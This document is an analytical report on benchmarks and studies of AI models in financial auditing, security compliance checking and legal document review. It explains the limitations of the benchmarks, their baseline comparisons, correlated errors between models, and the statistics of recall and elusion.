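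Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, made no mistakes in this test, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything. A firm therefore can't assume that a newer version will raise fewer false alarms. Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to some planted errors that stood out because they had decimals, such as $534.66 million, in statements that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the errors, Sonnet 4 found 79% of them, still with no false alarms.

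Zero false alarms in 43 statements is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 8.2%, by Panda's calculation. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 filings contain an error. A tool that finds 79% of errors would catch about 16 of them, but at the 8.2% rate it would also raise about 80 false alarms on the 980 correct filings. The auditor would have to investigate about five false alarms for every real error the tool caught.

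Panda's rule-based program shows why fixed rules don't remove this problem. With 15 relationships that always hold in the data, it raised no false alarms but found only about half the errors. With 30 relationships, including some that hold only when every component is visible, it found all the errors but also flagged every correct statement. Someone has to decide which rules apply to an incomplete set of figures, and to do that they need to know what the figures leave out.

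### Explaining an error and citing the standard

An auditor must find errors, explain them and identify the accounting standards they break. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all three tasks. They had GPT-4 invent transactions to match 371 statements from large companies, then plant errors such as a missing row, a wrong number or an item in the wrong category. The model being tested had to compare the transactions with a statement.

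Both models recognised every correct statement and every faulty one in the samples tested. GPT-4's scores on statements with a single error fell as the task became more specific:

| Step | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the statement is wrong | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 90% |
| Find the wrong entry | 74% |
| Cite the right standard as first choice | 26% |
| Include the right standard in the top five | 52% |
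| Complete every step | 4% |

The detection score was perfect partly because the transactions were invented. In one example from the instructions to GPT-4, three transactions account for Meta's entire cash balance. Real ledgers are far larger and messier, which makes errors much harder to spot.

The 4% also needs careful interpretation, because it counts only the cases in which GPT-4 met every requirement. If success at each step were independent, GPT-4 would name the error type, find the entry and cite the right standard in about 17% of cases (0.90 × 0.74 × 0.26). The rest of the drop to 4% comes from requirements on the wording of the explanation and on the corrected table. The table needed a similarity score above 0.99 against the reference, but GPT-4's tables averaged 0.78.

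The reference answers are less reliable for citations than for arithmetic, because GPT-4 supplied the citation when it planted the error, and more than one standard can apply to the same error. The score also depends partly on a separate search tool that looked up the standards. Above all, GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its 26% score is weak evidence of how well a model from late 2026 would cite standards.

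For *FinRule-Bench*, Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote accounting rules as programs and used the programs to produce the reference answers. Models did well when checking a table against one stated rule, but much worse when they had to choose the broken rule from a set or find several violations at once.

When a standard needs interpretation, people may not agree on a reference answer. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models against judgments by auditors at PwC Germany on whether passages in financial reports met particular accounting requirements. The auditors marked 23 of the 120 cases under German rules "unclear". They marked 82 of the 100 cases under international rules "no". On the international cases, GPT-4 averaged 72% on a measure that combines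 precision and recall, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored at least 74%.

Definitions remain a difficulty for newer checking systems. *FinVerify* (November 2026), a system for checking the answers of financial agents, is precise when it can recompute a value from tagged filings. When a question depends on how someone defines a financial measure, it can approve an internally consistent answer that starts from the wrong item.

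### Fraud cases

Fraudulent accounts can pass every arithmetic check, because the people who prepare them want them to look normal. In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 84 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had taken action over a company's accounts. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 and several Qwen models, on three tasks.

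In the first task, the model is given the original profit figures, the corrected ones and management's explanation, and must decide whether the explanation is right. Five of the eight models scored 100%, but so would a program that rejected every explanation, because all 34 in the set are wrong.

In the second task, models judge whether a passage from a company's report is misleading. All 294 passages are misleading according to the reference answers, but GPT-5.5 identified only 12 of them (4%). The highest-scoring model, a Qwen reasoning model, identified 24.5%. Since the set contains no honest passages, Qwen's higher score could reflect either better detection of deception or a greater tendency to label any passage misleading.

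Many of the passages also lack the information that would reveal the deception. In one passage, the newspaper publisher Tribune attributed a 2% rise in revenue in 2002 to better results in publishing, broadcasting and entertainment. Two of its newspapers had inflated their circulation figures, but the passage doesn't mention circulation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered that the passage was not misleading, a reasonable conclusion from the text it had.

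A model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Premier Financial Bancorp, a group of banks, had hidden its loan losses. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both classified its passage as misleading, but only because it gave total assets of $62 million alongside loans of $332 million. If those figures had been consistent, the models might have accepted the passage.

GPT-5.5's results here are almost the reverse of those on FinVerBench, where it reported problems in all 43 correct sets of statements. On FinVerBench it had a checklist of sums to test on incomplete figures, while here it had a plausible passage and little to check it against. How readily the model reports a problem depends heavily on the prompt and the evidence.

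In the third task, the model is given a description of the misconduct, drawn mainly from the SEC's findings, and assigns it to one of five categories, such as recording revenue too early. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 52%. Always choosing the most common category would score 37%. Because the task tests classification after an investigation, it gives no evidence that the model could have detected the fraud.

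### Comparing the tasks

The table compares scores from the different benchmarks with those of a program that gives the same answer every time.

| Task | Model | Score | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute a value, hard cases (*AuditFlow*) | GPT-6 Astra, in use by October 2026 | 85% alone, 93% with tools | Near 0% |
| Decide whether simplified statements contain an error (*FinVerBench*) | GPT-5.5, in use by May 2026 | 59% | 59% |
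| Cite the right accounting standard (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4, from 2023 | 26% | Not reported |
| Judge management's explanation of profit (*AuditFraudBench*) | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Recognise a misleading passage (*AuditFraudBench*) | GPT-5.5 | 4% | 100% |
| Name the type of misconduct (*AuditFraudBench*) | GPT-5.5 | 52% | 37% |

The strong arithmetic result is the most reliable, because the reference answers are exact and the models are recent. The low score on standards is weaker evidence about current AI, because it belongs to the oldest model in the table. The even weaker fraud scores support no firm conclusion about ability in either direction, because they depend so much on the missing honest cases.

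Honest cases would be hard to add. A company that has never faced an SEC action may still be dishonest, so researchers can't simply label its reports as correct. The SEC's files contain only the frauds that someone detected and the SEC chose to pursue, and undetected frauds may look different. Inspection findings and restatements also record only the problems that came to light.

Auditors also request evidence beyond what a test case supplies and revise their judgments as it arrives, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. At Tribune, an auditor could have asked for the records behind the circulation figures and compared them with newspaper returns and payments. A model that answers "not misleading" after reading one paragraph has had no chance to do this. A better test would let the model request such records and would score both its choice of records and its final answer.

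## Tests of AI on security controls

Compliance with a security standard rarely has a right answer that anyone can calculate, like a total in a company's accounts, because many clauses describe only an aim. For example, the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires security appropriate to the risk but does not specify what share of its data a company must encrypt. Someone has to translate such a clause into a rule before a program can check it, so a high score on a test shows only that the program applies that person's translation well.

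### Turning a clause into a rule

*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that shows each step of this translation. It covers 26 requirements from four sources, including the GDPR and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Each rule is a list of conditions, and each condition names a field in the evidence, a comparison and an expected value. The verdict is "compliant" if all of a rule's conditions hold, "non-compliant" if none do and "partially compliant" otherwise. No language model is used to reach the verdict, so the same evidence always gives the same result.

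One rule, linked to Article 32 of the GDPR, has three conditions: stored data is encrypted, data in transit is encrypted, and encryption coverage is at least 95%. In the test case, an invented energy company meets the first two conditions but reports 85% coverage because one database is awaiting an upgrade. The program returns "partially compliant" with a score of two thirds, along with the field that failed, its value and the threshold. An engineer can see what to fix, and an auditor can trace the finding to the clause and the evidence.

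The calculation is simple because people made the difficult decisions earlier. Article 32 lists encryption among the measures to use where appropriate, so the designers chose the 95% threshold themselves. The same company would pass with a threshold of 80%. Someone also has to decide what the percentage measures, because 85% of databases could hold a much smaller share of customer records if the largest database is unencrypted. The formula for the verdict is also a choice. Under this one, a company that meets the other two conditions scores two thirds whether its coverage is 94% or zero.

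The rule on multi-factor authentication has a 90% threshold, so a company with 95% coverage passes even if the missing 5% includes an administrator account. The program also applies this rule to three standards, so someone had to decide that all three require the same thing. When the team compared seven of its links between standards with official US references, four matched exactly and three led to a related control.

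The prototype gave the expected verdict in all 11 test cases, which is good evidence that the software works as designed. Because one person wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected verdicts, the result is only weak evidence that the rules are right. The team also found that the prototype accepts a declaration without proof, a serious weakness for any commercial SOC 2 tool that might receive false evidence.

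A rule must also specify what missing evidence means. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) tested language models on 240 questions about a company's controls, using 45 of its documents, and deployed the system at a Big Four accounting firm. The models could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence". GPT-4 recognised only 55% of the non-compliant cases. When the team counted "no evidence" as a failure, the system's recall of failures rose to 85% (64 of 75), with 25 compliant controls wrongly flagged.

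Most of that gain came from redefining the labels. The new definition makes sense if a supplier has to prove its compliance, but it treats a missing document the same as a missing control. The firm's analysts also passed suppliers whose cloud provider met the requirement for them. The models failed these suppliers until the researchers added examples of the analysts' rule to the prompt.

### What code can show

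The SOC 2 criteria leave even more to whoever turns them into checks, since they set objectives and let each company choose its measures. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), Vanta, which sells compliance software, tested code written by three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). The models wrote a file storage tool, a login service, a database configuration and a program for uploading personal data. Before they wrote any code, Vanta drew up 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each task. For criterion CC6.1, on access security, the items included whether the code encrypts stored files and whether it keeps passwords out of the source code. Another team could choose different items, and Vanta cautions that code scoring 100% would not necessarily pass an audit.

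Many criteria can't be read from code at all:

- the control environment, communication, risk assessment, monitoring and control activities (CC1 to CC5)
- physical access to buildings and equipment (CC6.4)
- the response to security incidents (CC7.3 to CC7.5)
- the management of vendors (CC9)
- tests of recovery plans (A1.3)
- the privacy criteria, which concern matters such as notice and consent.

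Even where code is relevant, it gives only part of the evidence. A program may include a function for closing accounts, but an auditor still has to find out whether anyone uses it when an employee leaves. Vanta also scored the code without running it.

Each model wrote each program twice. The first prompt did not mention security, and the second added one sentence stating that the data was sensitive and the program was subject to SOC 2. The table gives the range across the three models.

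| Program | No mention of security | With the SOC 2 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database configuration | 77–88% | 100% |
| Upload of personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| File storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |

Vanta reports that the sentence raised scores by 23 to 50 percentage points, but that range omits the smaller gains. Across all 12 comparisons, the gains ran from zero, for Fable 5's login service, to 50 points. Each score comes from a single attempt, so a difference of a few points means little, but the large gains are more informative. The sentence named no specific control, so the models could evidently apply many measures that they left out without it. The sentence did not help with multi-factor authentication, which no login service provided for under either prompt.

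Vanta expected models to be weak at setting up infrastructure and predicted a score of 40% to 60% for the database configuration, but the first two models both scored 77%. Vanta then proposed that models include a control when it is part of how programmers normally write that kind of code. For example, a database template has a setting for encryption, while the storage tool works without the extra commands that secure it. This explanation is plausible, but Vanta came up with it after seeing the results from four programs and has not tested it.

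The scoring rule also explains part of the difference between the database and storage scores. Since 2023, Amazon's storage service has encrypted new files and blocked public access to new storage areas by default, but Vanta gave credit only if the code turned these protections on. Crediting the defaults raises the storage tool's score from 47% to 60%. The stricter rule suits a test of what the model wrote, but an auditor checking whether the files are encrypted would count the defaults.

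Vanta scored the first 16 programs with both a text-pattern search and a language model that was not told which model had written the code. The two methods disagreed on 27 of 216 judgments, and the pattern search was stricter in 21 of those. It wrongly flagged one rule for allowing open network access because the rule contained the address range it was meant to reject. In a later program, the search passed a database that, outside production, would be deleted without a final backup, because the code calculated the setting instead of writing it out.

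The model passed 172 items, close to the total of 169 that Vanta's reviewers reached. But the totals could be similar even if the verdicts on individual items differed. The reviewers also concentrated on items that the pattern search had failed, so they may have missed some that it had wrongly passed.

The results of any search for dangerous code also depend on which practices are on its list. Vanta's first list had four dangerous practices, and reviewers confirmed none of them in the 16 programs. After Vanta added five more, it found three serious flaws in two of the same programs. One of the flaws could let an outsider run commands on the server.

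### Where models agree and disagree

Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026), in *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, used language models as auditors. A GitHub Actions workflow is a file that automates steps such as building, testing and releasing software. It may have access to passwords and permission to change the code, so a badly configured one is a security risk. The researchers drew 30 criteria from GitHub's documentation and selected 95 workflows at random from Java projects. Four small open models answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each of the 2,850 pairs of criterion and workflow. All four agreed on 27% of the pairs, three agreed on 39%, and the remaining 35% were split.

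Agreement was 91% on modularity (how a workflow divides its work into jobs and steps), 55% on security, 41% on the computing environment and 33% on permissions. Abrokwah and Ghaleb conclude that structural, deterministic rules are easier for models than rules that depend on context. Some of the disputes support this. Models required checks on user input in workflows that take no input, and they required local files to be fixed to a particular version, which GitHub does not allow.

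However, high agreement on a theme is a poor reason to treat its criteria as deterministic, because agreement does not reliably show which criteria are fixed rules and which need judgment. One modularity criterion is whether "complex" commands are split into smaller steps, and competent people could easily differ over what is complex. One security criterion is whether each outside component is tied to an exact version, which a short script could check.

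GPT-5 then reviewed the 988 split items and settled 564 by siding with the majority, which left 424 (43%) for a person to review. The researchers examined only 79 of these. They describe the drop from 424 to 79 as an 81% reduction in manual work, but it comes from leaving the other 345 unreviewed.

The paper also reports that GPT-5 agreed with expert judgment 87% of the time on the 79 cases. But GPT-5 was right on only 48% of the 295 hand-checked judgments from the same review, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures. Gemma 3, which had the highest agreement rate of the four small models at 90%, was right on 25% of those judgments. The hand-checked judgments came from disputed cases and were probably harder than average, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the whole checklist.

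The study's main finding about the workflows, that they met 38% of the criteria, also depends on how the researchers counted "not applicable" answers, which made up 43% of evaluations. They write that they excluded these answers, but they calculated the 38% from all 2,850 items. Excluding them would raise the rate to about 66%.

### Repeatability and agreement with experts

In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran eight small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an ordinary computer. The models judged whether three real sets of company policies covered the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, a companion to ISO/IEC 27001. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of certified auditors, which they used as the reference answers.

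To test repeatability, the team set the temperature to zero and repeated 98 runs of 93 controls each, but they published no figure for how often the answers stayed the same.

IBM's Granite 4.1 8B had the highest *agreement with experts*, matching 225 of 279 verdicts (80.65%). A program that always answered "covered" would have matched 61%. Granite's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.528, and the other models ranged from 0.04 to 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper calls the reference answers a consensus but doesn't report how often the auditors would agree with one another, so readers can't tell how close 81% is to the level a second auditor would reach.

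Some errors came from the prompt, which quoted each ISO requirement next to the company's policy. One model reported that the policy covered data masking when only the requirement mentioned it. In the examples the team examined, the models' confidence scores varied more with which verdict they gave than with whether it was right. A tool that refers only low-confidence answers to an auditor, as in the FRC's contract example, would then miss many of its errors.

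In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) gave five larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, an invented supplier's answers to 18 security questions. Each model rated the risk from 0 to 10 in five separate conversations. The models were consistent from one conversation to the next, but they rated the risk lower than 50 human professionals did. Because the supplier was invented, no later breach could show whether the models or the professionals were right. A company that wants its own experts' level of caution would have to correct for the difference, since making the models more consistent would not remove it.

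ReCon tested only whether documents covered a control, but an auditor usually also needs to know whether the control works. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) had AI models judge whether a fictional company had implemented 3,497 requirements of IT-Grundschutz, the German government's security standard. The best model, GPT-4.1, chose the right one of four labels 32% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 82%. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, but only 97 of the reference answers are "no".

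Muth and Margraf conclude that models can't distinguish a mention of a control from proof that it exists. They may be right, but the documents may also lack that proof, and a careful auditor would then have withheld many of the same "yes" verdicts. In a better test, auditors would label the requirements using only the documents the models received.

Their system also uses fixed rules for some steps. Under one rule, if a critical business process depends on a server, the server needs strong protection too. The rule is exact, but it applies only to dependencies that a model has found. The best model found 70% of the dependencies, so an important server could still get too little protection.

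### Is agreement between models evidence that they are right?

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is some evidence that they are correct, but much weaker evidence than it looks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding asked models each question 50 times and found that more consistent answers were more often right. But on a set of hard science questions, 48% of the answers that GPT-4.1 gave at least 80% of the time were wrong.

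Two different models make a better check only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. Applied to an audit, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that each model passes a control that is actually missing, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both pass it is

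*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each passed 20 of every 100 missing controls and their errors were independent, both would pass about four of the same ones. With a correlation of 0.36, both would pass about ten. Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation between models from the same family when they read the models' verdicts from internal activity instead of text. Between families the correlation was 0.26, so using models from different companies would only reduce the number from about ten to about eight. In tests of 15 open models on factual claims, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

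Adding more models brings diminishing returns because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. More capable models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors. None of these tests used security controls, so the numbers may differ in an audit, but an auditor has no reason to assume that the errors are independent.

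An auditor can catch some mistakes without reference answers by asking each model, in separate questions, whether every administrator account has multi-factor authentication and whether at least one lacks it. If a model answers "yes" to both, one answer must be wrong. This check misses consistent errors, such as answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second when an account is unprotected.

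Disagreement between models still helps decide what a person should review first. Reviewing only disputed items is risky, though, because a missing control that every model passes would never reach a reviewer. In the GitHub study, people checked only disputed items, and 1,862 judgments stood because at least three small models agreed. To estimate how often the models agree on a wrong answer, people have to check a random sample of the agreed items. If they found five errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate would probably be between about 2% and 11%.

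## Measuring errors in AI document review for litigation

For more than a decade, lawyers in the United States have used random samples to measure the errors of document review software. Relevance is a judgment, but the lawyer asks the same yes-or-no question about every document, and a large case can involve hundreds of thousands of documents. Comparing the software's answers with an expert's on a random sample therefore gives an estimate of the software's error rate on the whole collection. An auditor deciding whether a company's security is sufficient asks that question only once, so the auditor has no collection of similar cases to sample.

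Strictly, a *relevant* document bears on the subject of the lawsuit, while a *responsive* one falls within the other side's request. Grossman and Cormack point out that lawyers often use the two words interchangeably. Error rates in document review normally concern responsiveness, even when people call it relevance.

### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, and its software selects some as relevant and discards the rest. An expert then reads a random sample of 1,000 without knowing what the software decided.

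| | Expert: relevant | Expert: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software selected | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Software discarded | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The three standard measures use different denominators:

- Recall = relevant documents selected ÷ all relevant documents = 60 ÷ 80 = 75%
- Precision = relevant documents selected ÷ all documents selected = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
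- Elusion = relevant documents discarded ÷ all documents discarded = 20 ÷ 900 = 2.2%

An elusion of 2.2% and a recall of 75% both reflect the same 20 missed documents. The elusion figure sounds much better, but it is low mainly because few of the documents were relevant. If 2% of a collection is relevant, software that discards everything has an elusion of 2% and a recall of zero.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers against treating elusion as the opposite of recall. In their example, a review discards 900,000 documents, 5% of which are relevant (an elusion of 5%). The review misses 45,000 relevant documents, and its recall is only 55%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

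A sample gives an estimate, so each figure needs a margin of error. If the measured recall is *r* and the sample contains *n* relevant documents, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*).

In the example, *n* is 80 because recall depends only on the relevant documents, and the other 920 are irrelevant. The margin is 9.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 65.5% to 84.5%. If the company drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. Using 1,000 for *n* by mistake would give a margin of only 2.7 points.

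As Ahmadia and colleagues explain, estimating recall with a margin of 5 points takes a sample of 385 *relevant* documents. Lawyers often say that a sample of 385 documents is enough for that margin, but if 8% of the collection is relevant, the expert has to read about 4,800 documents to find 385 relevant ones.

The problem is worse when relevant documents are rarer. In another of their examples, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones, and the software selects 8,500 documents. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as known, when it was estimated from an earlier sample.

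A sample with no errors can also mislead. When reviewers find no relevant documents among *n* discarded ones, they can be 95% confident that elusion is below about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. For a clean sample of 300, that limit is about 1%. In the collection of 500,000, however, 1% of the discarded documents is about 4,900, nearly half of all the relevant ones. The lawyers could report that they found no errors in their sample even if recall was as low as 51%.

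### How courts came to accept review software

Lawyers' impressions of their own searches are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 1985 experiment that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced legal practitioners used keywords to search the documents of a real case. They believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they were finding only about 20%.

Having people read every document is not a safe alternative to AI review, because they can miss many of the relevant ones. The human reviewers studied by Grossman and Cormack (2011) missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack also found evidence that well-designed technology-assisted review (TAR) can give better results than exhaustive manual review, while people read only a small fraction of the documents.

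In the TAR of that period, lawyers labelled a set of training documents, and the software learned which patterns of language went with each label. The lawyers compared its predictions with their own labels on a separate *control set* and added more training documents until the predictions were accurate enough. The software then ranked the whole collection, and people read only the documents above a cut-off. In continuous or *active learning*, a later method, the software updates its ranking as people work and usually gives them the highest-ranked unread documents next. With generative AI, instead of labelling training documents, a lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, tests it on a sample and revises it.

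*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first US ruling to approve TAR. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, reviewed the research and concluded that computer-assisted review "appears to be better than the available alternatives". He also thought courts probably could not approve a stopping point until the parties had trained the software and checked its results. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that openness about quality checks helped win the court's approval. In 2015 Peck ruled in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review.

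### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, which compares generative AI with an older technology-assisted review (TAR) workflow on the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not if it merely mentioned opioids or sales.

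One review used Relativity's aiR for Review, a tool based on a large language model. The other used Relativity's Active Learning software with a team of 24 people from Cimplifi, the review company that also hosted the documents. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), the reviewers did not know they were part of a study, so they had no special reason to be more careful than usual.

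Relativity makes both products and has a commercial interest in the newer one doing well. It also distributes the report. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent but doesn't state who paid for it.

To create the reference answers, one expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's results and marked 73 as relevant. The published recall figures imply that the AI found 64 of the 73 and the older workflow found 47. The intervals and the last row of the table follow from those counts.

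| | Generative AI | Active learning with 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| 95% interval for recall | 80% to 95% | 53% to 75% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |
| Relevant documents missed in the whole collection | About 400 | About 1,200 |

The AI's recall has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so it could have found anywhere from four fifths of the relevant documents to nearly all of them. The difference between the two workflows is more certain. Both reviewed the same 73 documents, and even if the documents they found overlapped as little as possible, chance would produce a gap of 17 documents less than 1% of the time.

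The AI's lower precision means more reading later. It selected about 22% of the sample, equivalent to roughly 9,900 documents in the full collection, while the older workflow selected about 12%. Reading all 9,900 at one a minute would take lawyers 165 hours, raising the total from 18 hours to 183. That would still be less than a fifth of the time the 24 reviewers needed.

The older workflow had also passed its own quality check. Neil Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, reports in *Gen AI TAR*, his commentary on the study, that the team sampled the documents it had set aside and calculated a recall of 100%. The random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Cameron explains that the usual check cannot detect relevant documents that a reviewer has read and wrongly rejected. The software also learns from those wrong labels. Redgrave attributes the 64% to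 this team and set-up, not to active learning in general, but the check's failure matters for any review that combines people and software. A sample has to include the documents that people rejected as well as those that the software discarded.

### When the expert looked again

After the blind review, the expert returned to 151 documents that he had marked not relevant but the AI had selected. This time he could see the AI's explanations and the passages it cited. He changed ten of his answers to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline.

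If the ten changes were right, the sample contained at least 83 relevant documents and the expert had missed 12% of them on his first reading. The AI's recall would rise from 64 of 73 (88%) to 74 of 83 (89%). The older workflow's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had also selected.

The second look could only improve the AI's score, because the expert re-examined only documents the AI had selected. He did not recheck the roughly 770 documents that both he and the AI had rejected. If 1% of those were relevant, the AI would have missed about eight more, and its recall would fall to 74 of 91, or 81%. When relevant documents are rare, a few mistakes by the expert can change the result by as much as the sampling margin. The interval in the table does not include this uncertainty, because the formula assumes that all the reference answers are right.

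It is also unclear why the expert changed his mind. Redgrave LLP treats the ten documents as relevant material that the AI helped him find, and notes that he kept his original answer in most cases. Cameron objects that a persuasive but wrong explanation could have produced the same change, which would be a form of automation bias. Nobody with greater authority reviewed the ten decisions, so the study can't show whether the AI corrected the expert or only persuaded him. Cameron proposes a test in which the expert also reconsiders documents he had marked relevant and an independent expert judges the changes. Researchers could also include some explanations for answers they know are wrong, then count how often the expert accepts them.

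### Relevance and issue coding

Robert Keeling, who led the Redgrave study, and colleagues at the firm also tested aiR for Review on 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files from a closed case in which a client had answered a regulator's subpoena (Keeling, Mangum et al., *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*). The tool used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Its reported recall was 89% in an early draft but 83.9% in the final article, published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* issue (2026).

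Two lawyers who had led the original review supplied the reference answers. They divided the 1,600 documents between them, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed. The team told them not to defer to the tool's predictions or to the earlier reviewers' answers, which is a weaker safeguard than keeping both hidden. The lawyers marked 559 documents as relevant.

| Tool's answer | Documents | Relevant according to the lawyers |
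|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 (85%) |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 (19%) |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 (2%) |
| Junk | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Error | 16 | 9 (56%) |

Recall was 83.9% (469 of 559 relevant documents), and precision was 84.7%. Most of the 90 missed documents were in the borderline group. Treating that whole group as relevant raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. If people read the 368 borderline documents and classified them correctly, recall would also reach 96.2%, with a precision of about 86%. The tool's uncertainty helped identify which documents needed human review, unlike the confidence scores in the ReCon test of security policies. The 16 errors also needed attention, since more than half of those documents were relevant.

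These rates may not hold for the client's whole collection, because the team chose a set number of documents from different employees and file types instead of drawing a simple random sample. The study also comes from the same law firm and uses the same product as the comparison on opioid documents, so neither result independently confirms the other.

The tool did less well at *issue coding*, labelling each document with the legal issues it concerns. The team chose the ten labels that the original reviewers had used most. The tool and the reviewers disagreed about at least one label on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The two lawyers examined those conflicts and sided fully with the tool on 44%, fully with the reviewers on 33% and partly with each on the rest.

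The article gives detailed results for three issues. For two of them, its percentages do not match its counts, so the table uses the counts.

| Issue | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 76 | 0 | 100% | 18% |
| 3 | 64 | 36 | 8 | 89% | 64% |
| 8 | 50 | 0 | 11 | 82% | 100% |

The recall figures are probably too high, because the lawyers examined only conflicts between the tool and the original reviewers. If both missed a label, nobody counted the error.

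The tool had poor precision on Issue 1 because it did not receive the documents' dates. The issue covered only 2023, but the tool selected documents from other years too. It also did badly on an issue that mostly involved spreadsheets and charts. On a separate set of industry-specific working papers, it could not detect ticked boxes, follow links to supporting documents or connect a file with its cover page. The team stopped that test after 50 documents.

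A newer model might interpret a spreadsheet better, but it could not recover a date or a tick that the software never passed to it. A fixed rule would work better for Issue 1. A filter on the date field could remove documents from other years before the model classified the rest by subject.

### Defending a review with statistics

Ahmadia and colleagues describe a process lawyers could defend if the other side challenged their review. The lawyers write down their criteria for finishing before they start. They then test the prompt on a random sample, typically of about 1,000 documents, and revise it if necessary before running it on the whole collection. At the end they draw another random sample from everything the process covered, whether software or people made the decision. That sample would include the wrongly rejected documents that the Redgrave team's check missed.

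Experts first label the final sample without seeing the earlier decisions. They then review every conflict between their labels and those decisions, and log each answer they change. This is fairer than the second look in the Redgrave study because it covers conflicts in both directions. Anyone with the log can calculate the results with and without the changes.

The article recommends no universal recall target, because the right level depends on what is at stake and how much more searching would cost. It also suggests that lawyers may be wise not to commit to a specific number before the review, or to keep the right to change it. That protects a party whose documents turn out to be unusually difficult, but the other side has less reason to trust a target that the party can lower after seeing the result.

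*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) warns that the focus on high recall and precision has encouraged people to game the measurements. For example, a party could keep drawing samples until one passes. Suppose the true recall is 70% and the target is 75%. A sample with 80 relevant documents would pass by luck about one time in five, and at least one of three such samples would pass nearly half the time. Someone who saw only the passing sample could not tell that others had been drawn. Parties can guard against this by recording the sampling plan in advance and reporting every sample.

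### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California considered whether the plaintiffs could demand error figures for LinkedIn's AI document review. The plaintiffs, who are LinkedIn Premium subscribers, accuse the company of monopolising its market and overcharging them. In May 2026, LinkedIn told them it would run 25 search strings on selected employees' files and then use aiR for Review on the results. The AI would make the final relevance decisions, and people would check samples from each category. The review covered 204,444 documents.

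The subscribers asked the court to forbid the initial searches and to make LinkedIn run the AI on the complete files of all 19 employees. They also wanted estimates of elusion, the error rate and the number of people checking the AI's work. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all these requests in an order entered on July 1, 2026.

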